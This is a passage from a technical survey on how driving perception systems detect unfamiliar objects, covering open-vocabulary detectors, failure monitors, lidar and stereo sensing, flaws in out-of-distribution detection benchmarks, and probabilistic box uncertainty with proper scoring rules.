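Speed is less of a problem than it was. De Martino and colleagues moved all of PixOOD's scoring onto the graphics processor and compiled the network for the hardware. This raised its speed on an embedded computer of the kind used in vehicles from 4 images per second to as many as 75, above their target of 25. But they measured accuracy on LostAndFound with images 2,048 pixels wide, while their main setting for the embedded computer is 640. At 640 pixels, an obstacle 40 pixels wide in the original image shrinks to about 12 pixels, less than the width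 of one DINOv2 patch.

### Detectors that take names as input

An open-vocabulary detector takes an image and a text prompt and draws boxes around the objects the prompt names. It uses a model such as CLIP, which places images and text in a shared feature space, so it can compare the features of an image region with those of the word "camel". Users can add a class by adding a word to the prompt, without retraining the detector.

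A text-prompted detector can look for more classes, but it still needs a list of them. If the prompts are "car", "pedestrian" and "bicycle", the detector isn't prompted to draw a box around a camel. A general prompt such as "obstacle" avoids listing every object, but the result then depends on what the model learned to associate with that word. Even so, the text-prompted detector in the OoDIS comparison found many road obstacles.

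Segment Anything (SAM), a model that outlines objects indicated by a prompt, has the same limitation. Shoeb and colleagues note that it does not outline an object unless prompted for it. Some systems use an anomaly map to prompt SAM, which gives cleaner outlines, but SAM cannot recover an object that the map missed.

One method in their comparison, LR, bases its anomaly score on SAM's features. It outlines the obstacles it finds very well and had the highest F1 on both datasets, 78.4% and 72.6%. But its FPR95 on LostAndFound was 100%, which means it would have had to flag every pixel on the road to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. Obstacles without a mask probably got the same score as the road around them, so no threshold could separate the two.

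Promptable models are more reliable for checking a detector's labels. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses SAM3, a later version of SAM that accepts text prompts. Suppose the detector labels a camel "horse". The method prompts SAM3 with "horse" and collects the boxes it returns. If one has an IoU of at least 0.2 with the detector's box and a high enough confidence, the method accepts the label. Otherwise it flags the object as unfamiliar. SAM3 has to recognise horses for this check to work, but it does not have to recognise camels.

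They tested this with Deformable DETR on the usual pairings of PASCAL VOC or BDD100K with COCO or OpenImages. The comparison method, RONIN, uses an image generator to repaint each object as its predicted class and measures how much the result differs from the original. The table gives AUROC followed by FPR95, in percent.

| Method | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
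|---|---|---|---|---|
| RONIN | 92.3 / 25.4 | 93.1 / 18.9 | 92.9 / 26.0 | 91.9 / 23.3 |
| SAM3-O2D2 | 97.5 / 6.6 | 94.6 / 16.5 | 98.5 / 4.6 | 98.4 / 5.0 |

These results come from only the first few hundred images of each dataset, but SAM3-O2D2 also outperformed RONIN on the full test sets. In a harder test, where familiar and unfamiliar objects could appear in the same image, SAM3-O2D2 had an AUROC of 94.1% and an FPR95 of 16.2%, compared with 81.7% and 51.2% for RONIN. The check took about 0.1 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, which a car is unlikely to have.

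The method mostly detects wrong labels, whatever their cause. At the threshold that accepts 95% of detections on familiar PASCAL VOC images, the remaining 5% are rejected and count as false alarms. Mistakes by the detector, such as a wrong class or a box with no object, made up 4.73 of those 5 percentage points. Correct detections that SAM3 failed to confirm made up the other 0.27. The method also accepted some unfamiliar objects, including a pineapple that both the detector and SAM3 mistook for a potted plant. It did worse on small objects, with an FPR95 of 21.7%, compared with 3.7% for large ones.

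Despite these results, SAM3-O2D2 does not help find objects that the detector ignores. It prompts SAM3 with the detector's own labels, so SAM3 had no prompt on the 37% to 76% of unfamiliar test images, depending on the datasets, where the detector reported no object. Prompting SAM3 with every known class might reveal a pedestrian that the detector had missed, but it would still miss the camel, which belongs to none of those classes.

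### Predicting that something is missing

A separate network can also estimate whether the detector is missing something, without finding the object itself. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub trained an early such monitor for driving video in *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020). It takes feature maps from the layers of the detector's backbone over ten consecutive frames and predicts which of five ranges the detector's mAP falls into. A predicted mAP below 0.4 triggers a warning.

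They trained the detector on one driving dataset and the monitor on another, then tested both on a third. With Faster R-CNN and a false alarm rate of 5%, the monitor caught 88% to 92% of the stretches with low mAP. A simpler monitor that used only the confidence, size and overlap of the detector's boxes caught 8% to 21%. A detector's boxes evidently contain little information about what is missing or wrong. The full monitor took 3.3 milliseconds, compared with 28 for the detector.

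The exact figures deserve some caution because some are inconsistent. In one test, the monitor caught 95% of the bad stretches with 6.4% false alarms, which implies an AUROC of at least 88.9%, but the paper lists 87.3%. A more basic limitation is that mAP covers only vehicles and pedestrians in these tests, so a detector that finds every vehicle and pedestrian but ignores a camel can still have a perfect mAP.

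Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, target missed people directly. Their monitor, KGFP, labels an image unsafe if the detector, YOLOv8, misses at least one person. It compares two descriptions of the image, one from YOLOv8's internal features and one from DINO, a general-purpose image network. A small trained network turns each description into a vector of 64 numbers, $e_{\text{det}}$ and $e_{\text{gen}}$, and the safety score is the cosine of the angle between them:

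$$s = \frac{e_{\text{det}} \cdot e_{\text{gen}}}{\lVert e_{\text{det}} \rVert \, \lVert e_{\text{gen}} \rVert}.$$

Training moves the vectors closer together when YOLOv8 found everyone in the image and further apart when it missed someone. Two random vectors with this many dimensions are almost at right angles, so an input that the monitor can't encode meaningfully should produce a low score and a warning.

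Zimmermann and colleagues used 64,115 COCO images containing people for training and threshold selection, and 2,693 for testing. They set the threshold to reject 5% of the safe images and measured how many of the people in the accepted images YOLOv8 had found. They used COCO-O, the collection of paintings, tattoos and bad-weather photographs, to test the effect of changed appearance.

| Monitor | COCO | COCO-O, weather | COCO-O, average |
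|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| DINO features only, trained on failures | 69.1% | 65.2% | 30.0% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

On ordinary images, the nearest-neighbour score barely separated safe from unsafe ones. Its AUROC was 54%, compared with 93% for KGFP. A detector can easily miss a familiar object, such as a person half hidden behind a car.

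Most of KGFP's advantage comes from learning from labelled failures with both sets of features. Replacing the angle with an ordinary classifier on the same features lowered the result only from 84.5% to 83.7%. Some of the AUROC may also come from recognising crowds. The test images contain four people on average, and the detector is more likely to miss someone when there are more people.

The rise from 64.3% to 84.5% comes from the monitor removing difficult images from the count, not from YOLOv8 finding more people. The people in those images still need some other form of protection. The benefit also shrinks sharply when people's appearance changes. The paper's conclusion reports about 85% on both familiar and new kinds of image, but its results average 34.2% on the new ones.

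KGFP has not been shown to work for camels, because the experiments did not include unfamiliar classes. Its training labels come from annotated people, and training it the same way for unfamiliar objects would require annotated images of those objects. An ignored camel might still make the two vectors differ more.

In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) monitor image quality, which removes the need for labelled failures. Their network learns to group images by blur, noise and compression, regardless of what the images show. The warning score is an image's distance from the average clean image. This score can reveal that the detector found nothing because the lens was foggy, not because the road was empty. However, because the method is designed to disregard content, it should give no warning when a sharp image contains an unfamiliar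 object, such as a camel.

### Measuring occupied space

Range sensors can detect an obstacle without recognising it. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Light travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second, so an echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds comes from a surface 30 metres away. The echoes form a three-dimensional cloud of points. A program can remove the points that belong to the road surface and mark the space around the remaining ones as occupied. A camel then appears as a cluster of points about two metres tall, whether or not any network has been trained to recognise camels.

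Stereo vision gets similar information from two cameras mounted side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the shift $d$ gives its distance:

$$z = \frac{fB}{d},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the distance between the cameras. With $f = 1000$ and $B = 0.3$ metres, a shift of 6 pixels means that the object is 50 metres away.

The advantage disappears if the system passes the points only to another network with a fixed list of classes, which can ignore the camel just as a camera-based detector can. In *DriveOSS* (2026), a dataset for finding unfamiliar objects in 3D driving scenes, anything outside the 19 known classes counts as an obstacle if it is on the drivable surface or right next to it. Cardboard boxes, rubbish bags and wooden boards on the road qualify, but a bench farther away does not.

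Occupied space is not always dangerous. Smoke, steam and dense fog reflect laser pulses, so a harmless cloud can look like a solid object or hide one behind it. An empty plastic bag may produce the same few points as a stone. Without a class label, the vehicle has to decide whether to brake based on the object's size, shape and movement.

Some solid objects produce almost no echo. Clean glass lets most of the pulse through or reflects it away from the sensor, so a lidar may measure the wall behind a glass door and report the space in front of the wall as free. A lidar can also miss low debris because the gaps between its beams widen with distance. Beams 0.2 degrees apart vertically are about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so a plank 10 centimetres high can lie between them. Even if a beam hits the plank, the program may remove the point along with the road surface.

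Stereo vision also has trouble with glass, and because it needs visible texture to match the two images, it struggles with blank walls and in the dark. Its distance error grows roughly with the square of the distance. In the example above, a half-pixel error shifts the object's estimated position by more than 4 metres, but at 10 metres by less than 20 centimetres. Cameras and lidar fail for partly different reasons, so they are useful together, but dense smoke or fog can impair both at once.

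## What the benchmarks for unfamiliar objects measure

Most of the AUROC and FPR95 figures given so far for SAFE, PLUM and other scores for detectors come from one benchmark. Du and colleagues released this benchmark in 2022 with VOS, their method of training on artificial outliers, and other researchers later adopted the benchmark. A detector can do very well on it while missing most unfamiliar objects.

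### The protocol that came with VOS

The tester runs a detector on familiar images from its training dataset (PASCAL VOC or BDD100K) and on unfamiliar images from COCO or OpenImages, which are supposed to contain no known class. The method under test scores every detection above the confidence threshold. Every detection on a familiar image counts as familiar, and every one on an unfamiliar image counts as wrong.

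If an image really contains no known class, any label the detector gives in it must be wrong, so nobody has to draw boxes around the unfamiliar objects. But a box on a camel then counts the same as a box on an empty patch of sand, and images without detections are left out of the result.

Montoya and colleagues counted the images that drop out of the evaluation because the detector reports no objects in them. With Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC, these were 27% of the OpenImages photographs and 36% of the COCO photographs. With training on BDD100K, the shares were 59% for OpenImages and 45% for COCO. Training with VOS lowered each share by only 3 to 6 percentage points. Published results for detectors trained on BDD100K and tested on OpenImages are therefore based on roughly 40% of the unfamiliar images.

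### A high AUROC with nine of ten camels ignored

Suppose the unfamiliar set has 100 photographs with one camel in each. The detector draws 16 boxes in these photographs, 10 on camels and 6 on sand or rocks. It also makes 100 detections in the familiar set. Of the 16 boxes, 14 score as less familiar than every familiar detection. The other two, both on camels, score as less familiar than 60 of the familiar detections and more familiar than the other 40.

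Pairing each familiar detection with each unfamiliar one gives 1,600 pairs. The familiar detection scores higher in 1,400 + 120 = 1,520 of them, so the AUROC is 95%. A threshold that accepts 95 of the familiar detections also accepts two of the 16 unfamiliar ones, so FPR95 is 12.5%. Both figures are better than PLUM's on PASCAL VOC, yet the detector drew no box on 90 of the 100 camels. The boxes on sand and rocks raised the AUROC from 92% to 95%.

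Montoya and colleagues found something close to this in one test, where they used LaRD, a score based on features from an intermediate layer, to score the detections of a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K. LaRD's AUROC on OpenImages photographs was 97.7%, but the system flagged 3.4% of the labelled unfamiliar objects and gave another 0.6% a known label. The detector produced no matching box for the other 96%.

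### Found, mislabelled or ignored

Montoya and colleagues built FindMeIfYouCan to reveal such omissions. They removed images containing known classes from the VOS benchmark, first by label and then by eye. For PASCAL VOC, they added more images from COCO and OpenImages and sorted them all into near and far sets. They call the unfamiliar images for BDD100K "farther" because, as measured with CLIP, they are less similar to the driving images than the near and far sets are to PASCAL VOC. The collection has 7,767 images.

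The benchmark adds unknown recall, which open-world tests also use, and other metrics based on human annotations of the unfamiliar objects. A box matches an object if their IoU is above 0.5. Let $N$ be the number of labelled unfamiliar objects. Of these, $F$ have a matching box that the system flags as unfamiliar, and $M$ have a matching box with a known label. Let $B$ be the number of flagged boxes that match no labelled unfamiliar object. Then

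$$\text{unknown recall} = \frac{F}{N}, \qquad \text{unknown precision} = \frac{F}{F+B}, \qquad \text{nOSE} = \frac{M}{N}.$$

The last of these, normalised open-set error, expresses the older count of mislabelled objects as a share of all unknown objects. In the camel example, the system flags 8 camels and 6 patches of sand or rock, and mislabels 2 camels. Unknown recall is 8%, unknown precision is 8/14 or 57%, and normalised open-set error is 2%. The system ignores the remaining 90% of the camels.

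The next table gives the results for the energy score on an ordinary Faster R-CNN, in percent. The ignored share is 100 minus recall and open-set error, so it is approximate.

| Known classes, unfamiliar images | AUROC | Unknown recall | nOSE | Ignored | Unknown precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, COCO near | 86.5 | 24.8 | 16.0 | 59 | 75.9 |
| VOC, COCO far | 82.3 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 80 | 66.3 |
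| VOC, OpenImages near | 81.5 | 15.2 | 18.1 | 67 | 73.6 |
| VOC, OpenImages far | 81.8 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 88 | 70.1 |
| BDD100K, COCO farther | 72.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 95 | 22.9 |
| BDD100K, OpenImages farther | 73.3 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 96 | 22.1 |

On OpenImages, the AUROC is almost the same for near and far objects, but unknown recall is less than half as high for far objects. Averaged over several detectors, the methods identified about 14% of near objects. In the farther sets, scores based only on features identified about 9% of objects, while scores based on class outputs, alone or combined with features, identified about 3%.

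Even with a perfect uncertainty score, the BDD100K detector in the table would have an unknown recall of only about 5%, because the score cannot flag objects that the detector has not boxed. Changing the detector had a larger effect. RT-DETR, also trained on BDD100K, reached an unknown recall of 25.0% on the COCO images with the Mahalanobis distance as its score, and mislabelled only 0.2%.

The old metrics, AUROC and FPR95, still have some use. Across all of Montoya and colleagues' results, they correlated moderately with most of the new metrics (coefficients between 0.56 and 0.70 in absolute value), but not with unknown precision.

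Each new metric can also mislead on its own. With the Mahalanobis distance on the PASCAL VOC detector, unknown precision on far COCO objects was 100%, but recall was 0.1%, because the system flagged almost nothing. A detector that never draws a box has a normalised open-set error of zero. Only recall and open-set error together show how many objects the detector ignored.

### Why near objects get more boxes and more wrong labels

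In image classification, near objects are usually harder to flag than far ones. The classifier scores every image, and a zebra gets much the same score as a horse. In detection, the object first needs a box that passes the confidence threshold, and resembling a known class helps it pass. A zebra can pass because it scores well as a horse, but a fallen ladder scores poorly for every known class, so the detector reports no box for it. Montoya and colleagues likewise suspect that the need to locate objects makes near ones easier to find.

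Because near objects get more boxes, more of them can also be mislabelled. In the table, 16.0% of near COCO objects and 9.8% of far ones were still mislabelled with the energy score. Among objects that had a box, however, the mislabelled share was about 39% for near objects and 50% for far ones. On OpenImages, that share was 54% for near objects and 47% for far ones. Much of the extra mislabelling of near objects therefore comes from their larger number of boxes, and the score isn't consistently worse on them.

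The drop in recall on the farther sets is not purely an effect of distance, because those results come from a detector with different training images and classes and a different confidence threshold.

The near sets also mix two kinds of object. Some resemble a known class, as a zebra resembles a horse, while others only tend to appear with one. Forks, carrots and oranges count as near because PASCAL VOC has the class "dining table", and clothing counts as near because of "person". The results for near objects therefore don't isolate the effect of visual resemblance.

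### Known objects in the unfamiliar images

The VOS protocol requires that the unfamiliar images contain no known classes. Wu and colleagues checked this for the 1,852 OpenImages photographs by running a detector that recognises more than 500 categories. It found 220 objects from known classes in 104 of the photographs. These objects made up 12.8% of the PASCAL VOC detector's detections in the unfamiliar images and 13.8% of the BDD100K detector's.

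If one of these photographs contains a car and the detector labels it "car", the detector is right. A good OOD score accepts the detection as familiar, and the benchmark records an error. Let $c$ be the share of detections that really show known objects and $f$ the true share of unfamiliar detections that the system accepts. If the system also accepts 95% of the stray known objects, the measured rate is

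$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,f + 0.95\,c.$$

With $c = 0.13$, a true rate of 40% appears as 47%, and a true rate of 10% appears as 21%. The distortion is largest for the best methods, and even a perfect method would appear to have a rate of 12%. Wu and colleagues found that including the 104 images raised FPR95 by 9.9 percentage points for PASCAL VOC and 5.6 for BDD100K.

The count depends on a network that makes mistakes, but Montoya and colleagues confirmed the problem when they inspected the images by eye for FindMeIfYouCan. They found people or parts of people in 106 images from the unfamiliar sets and dining tables in 142. The original annotators had often labelled the plates and food but not the table underneath, so a search through the labels alone would have missed those tables.

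The reverse error occurs in the familiar images. Wu and colleagues estimate that 8.7% of PASCAL VOC test images and 16.5% of BDD100K test images contain at least one unfamiliar object. Their examples include penguins and camels. If the detector labels a camel "horse" and the OOD score flags it, the benchmark counts the flag as a false alarm.

This also shifts the threshold. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 detections counted as familiar are really camels, and the score correctly ranks them as the least familiar. A threshold set to reject 5% of the 1,000 rejects 50 detections, including all 30 camels. It therefore rejects only 20 of the 970 real known objects, or about 2%. A threshold that rejected 5% of the known objects would be stricter and would catch more unfamiliar objects in the test.

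Wu and colleagues also attribute some of the high FPR95 to known objects that look unusual, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. When they removed these from the PASCAL VOC test, FPR95 for the nearest-neighbour score fell from 53.8% to 44.7%. This improvement deserves less weight than the correction for mislabelled images, because the unusual objects still belong to known classes and a system in use will meet some. They were also identified by feature distance, so removing them tends to remove the cases that a distance-based score handles worst. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting results with and without these objects.

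### Recognising the dataset instead of the object

In the VOS benchmark, familiar and unfamiliar images come from different datasets, for example driving videos and everyday photographs. A score based only on whether an image looks like a frame from a driving video would separate the two groups almost perfectly, without using any information about the objects. Such a score would not help in a car, where an unfamiliar object such as a camel appears in the same video as familiar traffic.

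Lee, Park and Kang tested for this shortcut with boxes that should contain no object. For each detection, they placed a box of the same size at a random position in the same image, where it overlapped no other detection. They compared the scores of these background boxes between familiar and unfamiliar images. If a score depends only on objects, its AUROC on these boxes should be 50%.

PLUM's background result was 73.5% with PASCAL VOC as the familiar data and OpenImages as the unfamiliar data, so its AUROC of 94.5% in that pairing is probably partly due to the images themselves. In the other three pairings, its background result was within 6 points of 50%. The background results for SAFE, which learns from perturbed training images, differed from 50% by 21 to 44 points, which supports the suspicion that it mainly recognises image statistics.

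The check is imperfect because a box that avoids all detections can still contain an object. If the detector missed a camel, a background box may land on it, and a change in the score would then be justified. Some of the departure from 50% could come from missed objects.

Taking the familiar and unfamiliar objects from the same dataset is a more direct test. In *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023) trained a detector on PASCAL VOC and compared the usual setup, with familiar objects from PASCAL VOC and unfamiliar ones from COCO, to one that took both from COCO, which includes all 20 PASCAL VOC classes. The table gives AUROC followed by FPR95, in percent.

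| Method | Familiar objects from VOC | Familiar objects from COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 78.5 / 74.3 | 74.1 / 81.6 |
| Energy | 77.6 / 64.3 | 76.0 / 70.1 |
| VOS | 87.5 / 49.1 | 74.4 / 81.7 |
| ICONP | 94.2 / 27.5 | 89.9 / 45.4 |

VOS beat the two simple scores, maximum softmax and energy, by about 9 points of AUROC in the usual setup. When the known and unfamiliar objects both came from COCO, it matched maximum softmax and scored slightly below energy. The second setup removes the shortcut, but its known objects no longer come from the dataset the detector was trained on. The drop could mean that VOS had relied on differences between the datasets, or that it handles horses and cars poorly in a new style of photograph. Either would be a problem for a vehicle that leaves the region where its developers collected the training data.

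Lee, Park and Kang ran a similar test and got a different result for VOS. When they took the familiar detections from COCO images, its AUROC changed by only 0.1 points. PLUM's changed by 0.6 points, while SAFE's fell by 28.4 points, from 78.6% on the benchmark to about chance. Lee, Park and Kang counted only familiar detections with the correct label, and the two teams used different variants of Faster R-CNN. These differences may explain part of the disagreement. There is strong evidence that SAFE depends on the shortcut, but it is still unclear whether VOS does.

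ICONP, Caldarella and colleagues' method, did better than the other scores in both setups because it trains on real unfamiliar objects. After deployment, people mark each of the system's warnings as right or wrong, without drawing boxes or naming classes. A small network learns from these answers to group the features of familiar objects together, apart from those of unfamiliar objects. ICONP's FPR95 on COCO classes unseen in training fell from 40.4% after the first training session to 25.0% after the fifth. The detector's features can evidently separate familiar from unfamiliar objects even within one dataset. However, the test covered only six unseen classes, and people again judged only objects that the detector had boxed.

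### What the newer metrics cannot count

Unknown recall and precision require a label for every unfamiliar object in the test images, and no dataset has that. COCO has labels for 80 classes, and camel is not one of them. If a detector correctly flags a camel in a COCO photograph as unfamiliar, the box matches no label and lowers unknown precision. Missing the camel doesn't change unknown recall. The precision of about 22% for the BDD100K detector may therefore be too low, since some of the flagged boxes could cover objects that nobody labelled.

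Montoya and colleagues keep AUROC and FPR95 in their benchmark because these metrics still work when an unfamiliar object has no label, as long as the image contains no known class.

The results also depend on the confidence threshold, so a single value of unknown recall describes one detector at one threshold. Montoya and colleagues chose the threshold for accuracy on known classes. A lower one would keep more boxes on unfamiliar objects for OOD scoring, but also more boxes on background.

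These metrics count all unfamiliar objects equally, so missing an orange on a kitchen table counts as much as missing a mattress on a motorway. The BDD100K detector is tested on ordinary COCO and OpenImages photographs, not road scenes. In Ilyas and colleagues' street-scene tests, an ordinary detector drew a box on between 26% and 61% of the unfamiliar objects, compared with about 5% here. Differences in detectors, thresholds and matching rules may all have contributed to this gap, so neither figure gives the chance that a particular car will miss an unfamiliar object.

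## Uncertainty about where an object is

The tests described so far treat a box as either good enough or not, usually based on whether its IoU with the object exceeds 0.5. A car that has to steer around a camel needs an estimate of how far the animal may extend beyond the box. Some detectors therefore predict a range of plausible positions for each edge instead of just one.

### From a number to a distribution

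An ordinary detector outputs four numbers for each box, for example the horizontal and vertical positions of its top-left and bottom-right corners. A probabilistic detector outputs a distribution for each number, most often a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the left edge has $\mu = 400$ and $\sigma = 5$ pixels, the true edge should lie between about 390 and 410 in 95% of such cases.

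The deviations come from an extra branch of the network. Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, copied the branch that predicts the box and trained the copy to predict a covariance matrix from the same features. The matrix's ten distinct entries are four variances and six covariances, which describe how errors in different coordinates vary together. A simpler version predicts only the four variances.

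Annotators draw a box but do not state how uncertain it should be, so the network has to learn the variance from its own errors. The usual training loss is the negative log-likelihood. For a true coordinate $b$ it is

$$L = \frac{(b-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The first term penalizes an error more heavily when the predicted standard deviation is small. The second term penalizes large standard deviations, which prevents the network from predicting very high uncertainty everywhere. For an error of 10 pixels, the loss is about 14.1 if the predicted standard deviation is 2 pixels and about 3.7 if it is 10 pixels.

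For an error of 10 pixels, the loss is lowest at $\sigma = 10$. The error on a new image is unknown, but the network can learn that boxes around half-hidden cars are typically off by 10 pixels and boxes around fully visible cars by 2. The variance therefore predicts the typical error, based on training objects with similar features.

Some detectors use distributions other than the Gaussian. YOLOv8 usually divides the distance from a reference point to each edge into 16 bins and predicts a probability for each bin. Probability spread over many bins indicates uncertainty, as a large $\sigma$ does. *An Uncertainty-aware DETR Enhancement Framework for Object Detection* (2025) keeps the Gaussian but reduces it to one number per box. It computes 95% intervals for the centre, width and height, forms a set of boxes from them, and subtracts the average of the five highest IoU values from 1.

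### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule compares a predicted distribution with the actual outcome and returns a number, where lower is better here. The rule is proper if no prediction has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other prediction has a worse one. Under a proper rule, a detector can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its uncertainty.

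Some detectors use direct moment matching, a loss that is not a proper scoring rule. It compares the predicted covariance with the squared error of each box. If the predicted mean for a box is exactly right, the loss is lowest at zero variance, even if predictions for similar boxes are often wrong.

The negative log-likelihood is proper and local, meaning it depends only on the probability density at the true value. Suppose two predictions give the true edge the same density, but one puts the rest of its probability within 10 pixels of the edge and the other puts it 200 pixels away. Their log-likelihoods are equal, but a distance-sensitive rule gives the first a better score because more of its probability lies close to the truth.

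The energy score is a distance-sensitive rule that is also strictly proper. For one coordinate it is

$$ES = \mathbb{E}\,|X - b| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X - X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the predicted distribution. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the true value. The second gives some credit for spread, without which a single point would always be the best prediction. For a whole box, the distances are between vectors of four coordinates, and Harakeh and Waslander estimated them from 1,000 draws per object.

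The following values are for an error of 10 pixels in one coordinate.

| Stated deviation (pixels) | Negative log-likelihood | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.9 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 23.8 |

Both rules give the best score to a deviation of about 10 pixels. The log-likelihood penalises a deviation ten times too small very heavily and one ten times too large only slightly, whereas the energy score penalises the one that is too large much more than the one that is too small.

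This energy score requires the true box, so it is useful only for training and testing, not for flagging objects during operation. It is unrelated to the energy that Liu and colleagues compute from logits.

### What log-likelihood training did to the variances

Any strictly proper rule would lead to the same result with unlimited data and a model that can represent the true distribution, but real detectors do not meet these conditions. Harakeh and Waslander tested how much the choice of rule matters by adding variance branches to DETR, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. They trained each detector on COCO with the log-likelihood, the energy score and direct moment matching, giving nine combinations.

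When trained with the log-likelihood, DETR and RetinaNet predicted wide distributions whether or not the box was accurate. Both compute the box loss on many badly placed boxes during training, and the log-likelihood heavily penalizes a narrow distribution around such a box. Faster R-CNN trains on few badly placed boxes, and its variances were similar with the log-likelihood and the energy score. With the energy score, all three detectors predicted distributions of a similar, smaller width.

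The table shows mAP on COCO and the calibration error, which measures how much the predicted probabilities for box coordinates differ from the observed frequencies. A calibration error of 0 is best.

| Detector | Training rule | mAP | Calibration error, COCO | Calibration error, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | Log-likelihood | 37.1% | 0.051 | 0.033 |
| DETR | Energy score | 40.0% | 0.007 | 0.017 |
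| RetinaNet | Log-likelihood | 35.1% | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| RetinaNet | Energy score | 36.0% | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | Log-likelihood | 37.1% | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| Faster R-CNN | Energy score | 37.3% | 0.005 | 0.012 |

The energy score reduced DETR's calibration error on COCO by more than 85%. The benefit was smaller on OpenImages photographs of the same classes, where differences in image style also matter.

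On boxes with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5, the wide distributions from log-likelihood training scored slightly better than narrower ones, because the errors there were large. Harakeh and Waslander still prefer the energy score for training, since well-placed boxes were more than twice as common. They recommend both rules for evaluation. Detectors trained with direct moment matching had good energy scores but poor log-likelihoods, which showed that their distributions were too narrow.

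In DETR, the predicted uncertainty fell steadily as boxes became more accurate. In RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, it did so only between an IoU of about 0.5 and 0.9. Below 0.5, the worst boxes had less predicted uncertainty than moderately bad ones. Harakeh and Waslander attribute this to training, which concentrates on boxes in the 0.5 to 0.9 range and gives the variance branch few examples outside it. This is worrying for unfamiliar objects because a box that covers only a small part of a camel, for example, could fall in the range where the variance is least informative.

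### Matching detections to objects

The scores above require a true box to compare with each predicted box. But a detector may return eight detections for an image with five objects, with no given pairing between them. The tester must first match detections to objects, and decide how to penalize missed objects and detections without an object.

Hall, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Object Detection*, proposed a score for the whole task, probability-based detection quality (PDQ). The detector reports Gaussian distributions for two opposite corners, from which PDQ calculates the probability that each pixel lies inside the box. Spatial quality $Q_S$ is high if the object's own pixels have high probabilities and pixels outside its true box have low ones. Label quality $Q_L$ is the probability assigned to the correct class. The quality of a pair is

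$$q = \sqrt{Q_S \, Q_L}.$$

An algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total quality. PDQ is this total divided by the combined number of matched pairs, missed objects and false detections. With two matched pairs of quality 0.6 each, one missed object and one false detection, PDQ is 1.2/4, or 30%.

Ordinary detectors scored only 5% to 18% on spatial quality because they output no uncertainty estimate for position. Hall and colleagues then estimated the corner distributions for a Faster R-CNN from the overlapping duplicates that non-maximum suppression normally deletes. PDQ rose from 11.9% to 28.4%, although mAP fell slightly, from 37.4% to 35.5%.

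A detector can achieve a high PDQ without distinguishing good boxes from bad ones. *The Probabilistic Object Detection Challenge* (Skinner, Hall and colleagues, 2019) reported a competition on simulated video from a moving robot. The leading entry at the time was a Faster R-CNN that used the same fixed covariance for every box. A constant covariance can improve the average score, but it does not indicate which boxes are likely to be wrong.

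Harakeh and Waslander showed with a small example that PDQ's spatial quality is not a proper scoring rule. They gave two predicted boxes the same variance, one 15 pixels too small on every side and the other 14 pixels too large. The second has the smaller error and scores better under both the log-likelihood and the energy score. But the first gets the higher spatial quality, 51.9% compared with 50.0%, because the measure treats pixels inside and outside the object differently.

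Hall and colleagues tested PDQ with a simulated detector and found that the detector's score was highest when its stated variance matched the true variance. Their simulation placed corner errors symmetrically around the true corners, so it could not separate the effect of oversized boxes from that of undersized ones. PDQ can also be manipulated. Harakeh and Waslander report that competitors raised their scores by replacing the class probabilities with complete certainty about one class.

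### Scoring the whole set of objects

*Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction* (Hess, Petersson and Svensson, 2022) treats all the objects in an image as one random set and computes the probability that the detector assigned to the annotated set, which avoids choosing a single matching. Each detection stands for at most one object, which exists with probability $r$ and has a distribution $p$ over classes and boxes. A separate function $\lambda$ describes objects that the detector may have missed, and its total, $\bar\lambda$, is their expected number.

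For an image with one detection and one object $b$, the negative log-likelihood is

$$L = \bar\lambda - \log\left[\, r\,p(b) + (1-r)\,\lambda(b)\,\right].$$

The first product inside the brackets covers the case in which the detection describes the object. The second covers the case in which the detection is false and the object was missed. The formula adds the two products, which avoids having to choose between the cases in advance.

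Suppose a pedestrian is 100 pixels wide and the detector's box is the correct size but 40 pixels too far to the right. The IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. A tester using a threshold of 0.5 records a false detection and a missed pedestrian, while one using 0.4 records a correct detection with a poor position.

In the set-based likelihood, the answer depends on the stated uncertainty. Suppose $r$ is 0.9 and the detector predicts an average of 0.1 missed objects, spread evenly over an image 1,000 pixels wide. For simplicity, only the horizontal position counts.

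| Stated deviation | Cost as a badly placed box | Cost as a false detection and a missed object | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 34.7 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| 40 pixels | 5.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 |

If a detector predicts a deviation of 5 pixels, an error of 40 pixels is so improbable that it is better explained as a false detection and a missed pedestrian. A second detector that makes the same error but predicts a deviation of 40 pixels gets a better score, because its larger uncertainty makes the box a reasonable description of the pedestrian.

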